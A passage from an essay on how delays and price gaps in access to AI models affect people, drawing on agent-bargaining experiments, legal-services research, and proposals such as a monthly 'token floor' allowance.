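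Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points for the four-month lag, although four months of progress at 14 points a year is less than 5 points. The two figures probably differ because scores rise in jumps. The first closed model to match an open one usually scores higher than it, so the closed models were already ahead at the start of the lag. Multiplying the lag by the rate of progress can therefore understate the gap.

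### When the delay matters

An experiment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how a 7-point gap between models can affect people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. In two parallel runs, the researchers randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models are 7 points apart on Epoch's index, a gap equal to half a year's progress.

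For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. People with Haiku did not notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and 11 of 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other preferred their Haiku result. The participants were volunteers at the company that sells both models, and the stakes were small.

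Other bargaining experiments agree more on the direction of the effect than on its details. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars, phones and houses. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but the choice of model mattered much more for the seller. Changing the buyer's model against a weak seller moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a weak buyer moved it by 14.9. If that holds in real markets, a better agent would help shops more than shoppers. Anthropic, however, found almost equal effects for buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply chains, how agents split the gains depended on which company had made the model, so a model with a higher score does not necessarily get a better deal.

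A client usually hires only one bidder, so a small gap in productivity can mean losing the whole job. Two freelance programmers may both be far more productive than they were in 2023, but if one can finish the job faster with a newer model, the other gets nothing. The newer model is then what Bostrom and Sandberg called a positional good.

Lawsuits work the same way. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that the outcome of a case depends on how good each side's lawyers are relative to the other's, so when both sides get better tools, each does more work to reach the same result. They point to digital documents, which should have made exchanging evidence cheaper, but lawyers requested more and overwhelmed each other with files. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than a thousand pages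 for every page shown at trial. On this view, a poor litigant has to keep paying for better AI just to avoid falling behind.

More people are already using cheap legal help in American courts, but there is little sign that they win more. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting cited more law than others, but judges dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. AI may have encouraged people with hopeless cases to file, which would raise the dismissal rate even if AI improved every complaint it was used to draft.

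Meanwhile the best lawyers have become more expensive. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, offer a model of how cheaper expertise can raise the price of the best expertise. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's most profitable markup is one divided by its clients' average sensitivity to price. If a firm has equal amounts of difficult and routine work, and a $1 rise in its hourly rate drives away 1 percent of the difficult work and 2 percent of the routine work, the average is 1.5 percent and the best markup is about $67 an hour. If cheaper firms with AI take all the routine work, only the 1 percent remains, and the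 best markup rises to $100. But Zhang and colleagues note that much of the movement of work between firms began before generative AI, so AI may explain little of the 13 percent.

### When it does not

Learning to read is different because a child benefits even if other children read better. Suppose a model needs 140 points on Epoch's index to teach reading well. The best models passed that level in late 2024, and a family whose model was a year behind would have had an equally good reading teacher from late 2025. The second family missed a year of lessons, which matters to a six-year-old, but after that it lost nothing, however far ahead the best models moved. When a task has a fixed standard, a delay causes a single loss rather than the yearly loss it causes when people compete. Many everyday uses have a fixed standard, such as translating a leaflet or understanding a form. Evans observes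 that some already work well on a small, old model that runs on the user's own phone.

Some legal problems also belong here. Estate planning has no opponent, as Curl and colleagues point out. Debt collection cases do have one, but more than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never reply, even though many of the suits have no merit and replying is not complicated. A year-old chatbot that helped them fill in the reply would do most of what the newest could. The main obstacle is the rules that bar anyone but lawyers from giving legal advice. A charity that trained volunteers to help New Yorkers with the reply form asked a federal court to protect it from these rules. A judge agreed, but New York appealed and a higher court overturned the order. It is unclear how the rules apply to chatbots. Desmos similarly spent thirteen years waiting for permission from exam boards.

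### A tool that can explain itself

The reason to expect AI to spread more evenly than phones is in the complements column. People who could not read could not learn how from a book, and people who were bad at searching the web could not use it to find out how to search better. But people can ask a chatbot how to use it, in their own words and in any major language, and with a voice version they don't need to read at all. Japan's late rise in AI use, which Microsoft links to better Japanese, suggests that language was a barrier and that companies can remove it by improving their models.

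Agents may remove another barrier, the skill of giving good instructions. In Anthropic's market, some people told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. The tough instructions made no significant difference to the chance of a sale or to what buyers paid, and sellers who gave them got more mainly because they had set higher asking prices. A poor person can acquire skill by practising, but a better model costs money, so if agents make skill less important, the remaining inequality may depend more directly on income.

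AI still needs the complements that the devices and networks it runs on need. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, cites unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy as obstacles to AI in South Asia. About 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. In sub-Saharan Africa, some 900 million people remain offline, so the reply that AI can explain itself to its users doesn't apply to them. That reply is strongest for the billions who already have a phone and a connection, and among them AI could well need fewer complements than the internet did.

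### Paying for access

Several people want governments or companies to even out access to AI. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap. Home broadband supports his view, since the adoption rate among the poorest Americans has not risen for six years.

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes the most specific plan, a "Token Floor" that would give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified AI company. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices, and the money would come from a levy on the biggest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already pays for the school internet discounts known as E-Rate. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer in Texas, compares today's gap in AI access with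 the decades rural Americans spent waiting for electricity.

Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. Moderate agent use costs $16 a day on Claude Fable 5.2, so $20 a month would pay for little more than one day. The same use on DeepSeek V3.2 cost 36 cents a day at late-2025 prices, so $20 would cover a whole month. Giving a $20 monthly allowance to each of the 23 million households that joined the last federal broadband subsidy would cost about $5.5 billion a year. Paying for one person in each household to use Fable 5.2 at the same moderate level for 21 working days a month would cost about $93 billion a year, before any bulk discount. Congress let the broadband subsidy lapse when it cost roughly $8 billion a year.

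A token floor could realistically guarantee basic chat, but not access to frontier agents. Yet Frazier's example is a Texas restaurant owner whose landlord, insurer and main competitor all use AI against her, and a fixed floor helps least in contests like these. It would still help her a good deal if she otherwise had no advice at all.

How an allowance is funded may matter more than its size. E-Rate has lasted since 1998 because a charge on phone bills pays for it, while the broadband subsidy depended on money that Congress had to renew. Schooling had a further advantage over AI tokens, which must be paid for every month, because a child taught to read in 1885 could still read in 1930 at no further cost to the state.

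Spending on access alone also fails, as it did with Peru's laptops. Dine's *We Have the Tools to Head Off the Newest Digital Divide* argues for spending on digital skills as well as affordability, because the Americans who struggle to get online are also falling behind on AI.

For poorer countries, the World Bank recommends "small AI": cheap tools built for one task and adapted to local languages, which can help farmers, teachers and health workers even where bandwidth is poor. Sweden's church campaign was similarly narrow, teaching people to read but not to write. A health worker checking a dose gains almost as much from an old model as from a new one, and if the tool runs on the clinic's own machine, no foreign government can switch it off. But small AI does little for a programmer in Lagos who competes for contracts with one in Boston.

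Altman's compute budget is the only one of these ideas that could shrink the delay. If everyone on Earth had a share of the newest model's computing time, people in poor countries would still have too little of it, but they would not be using an older version. Frazier objects that a single company would control it, and the column on withdrawal gives reason to worry about that. Altman has also suggested that people could sell their share, and the poorest would have the strongest reason to sell. He has not set a date or an amount.
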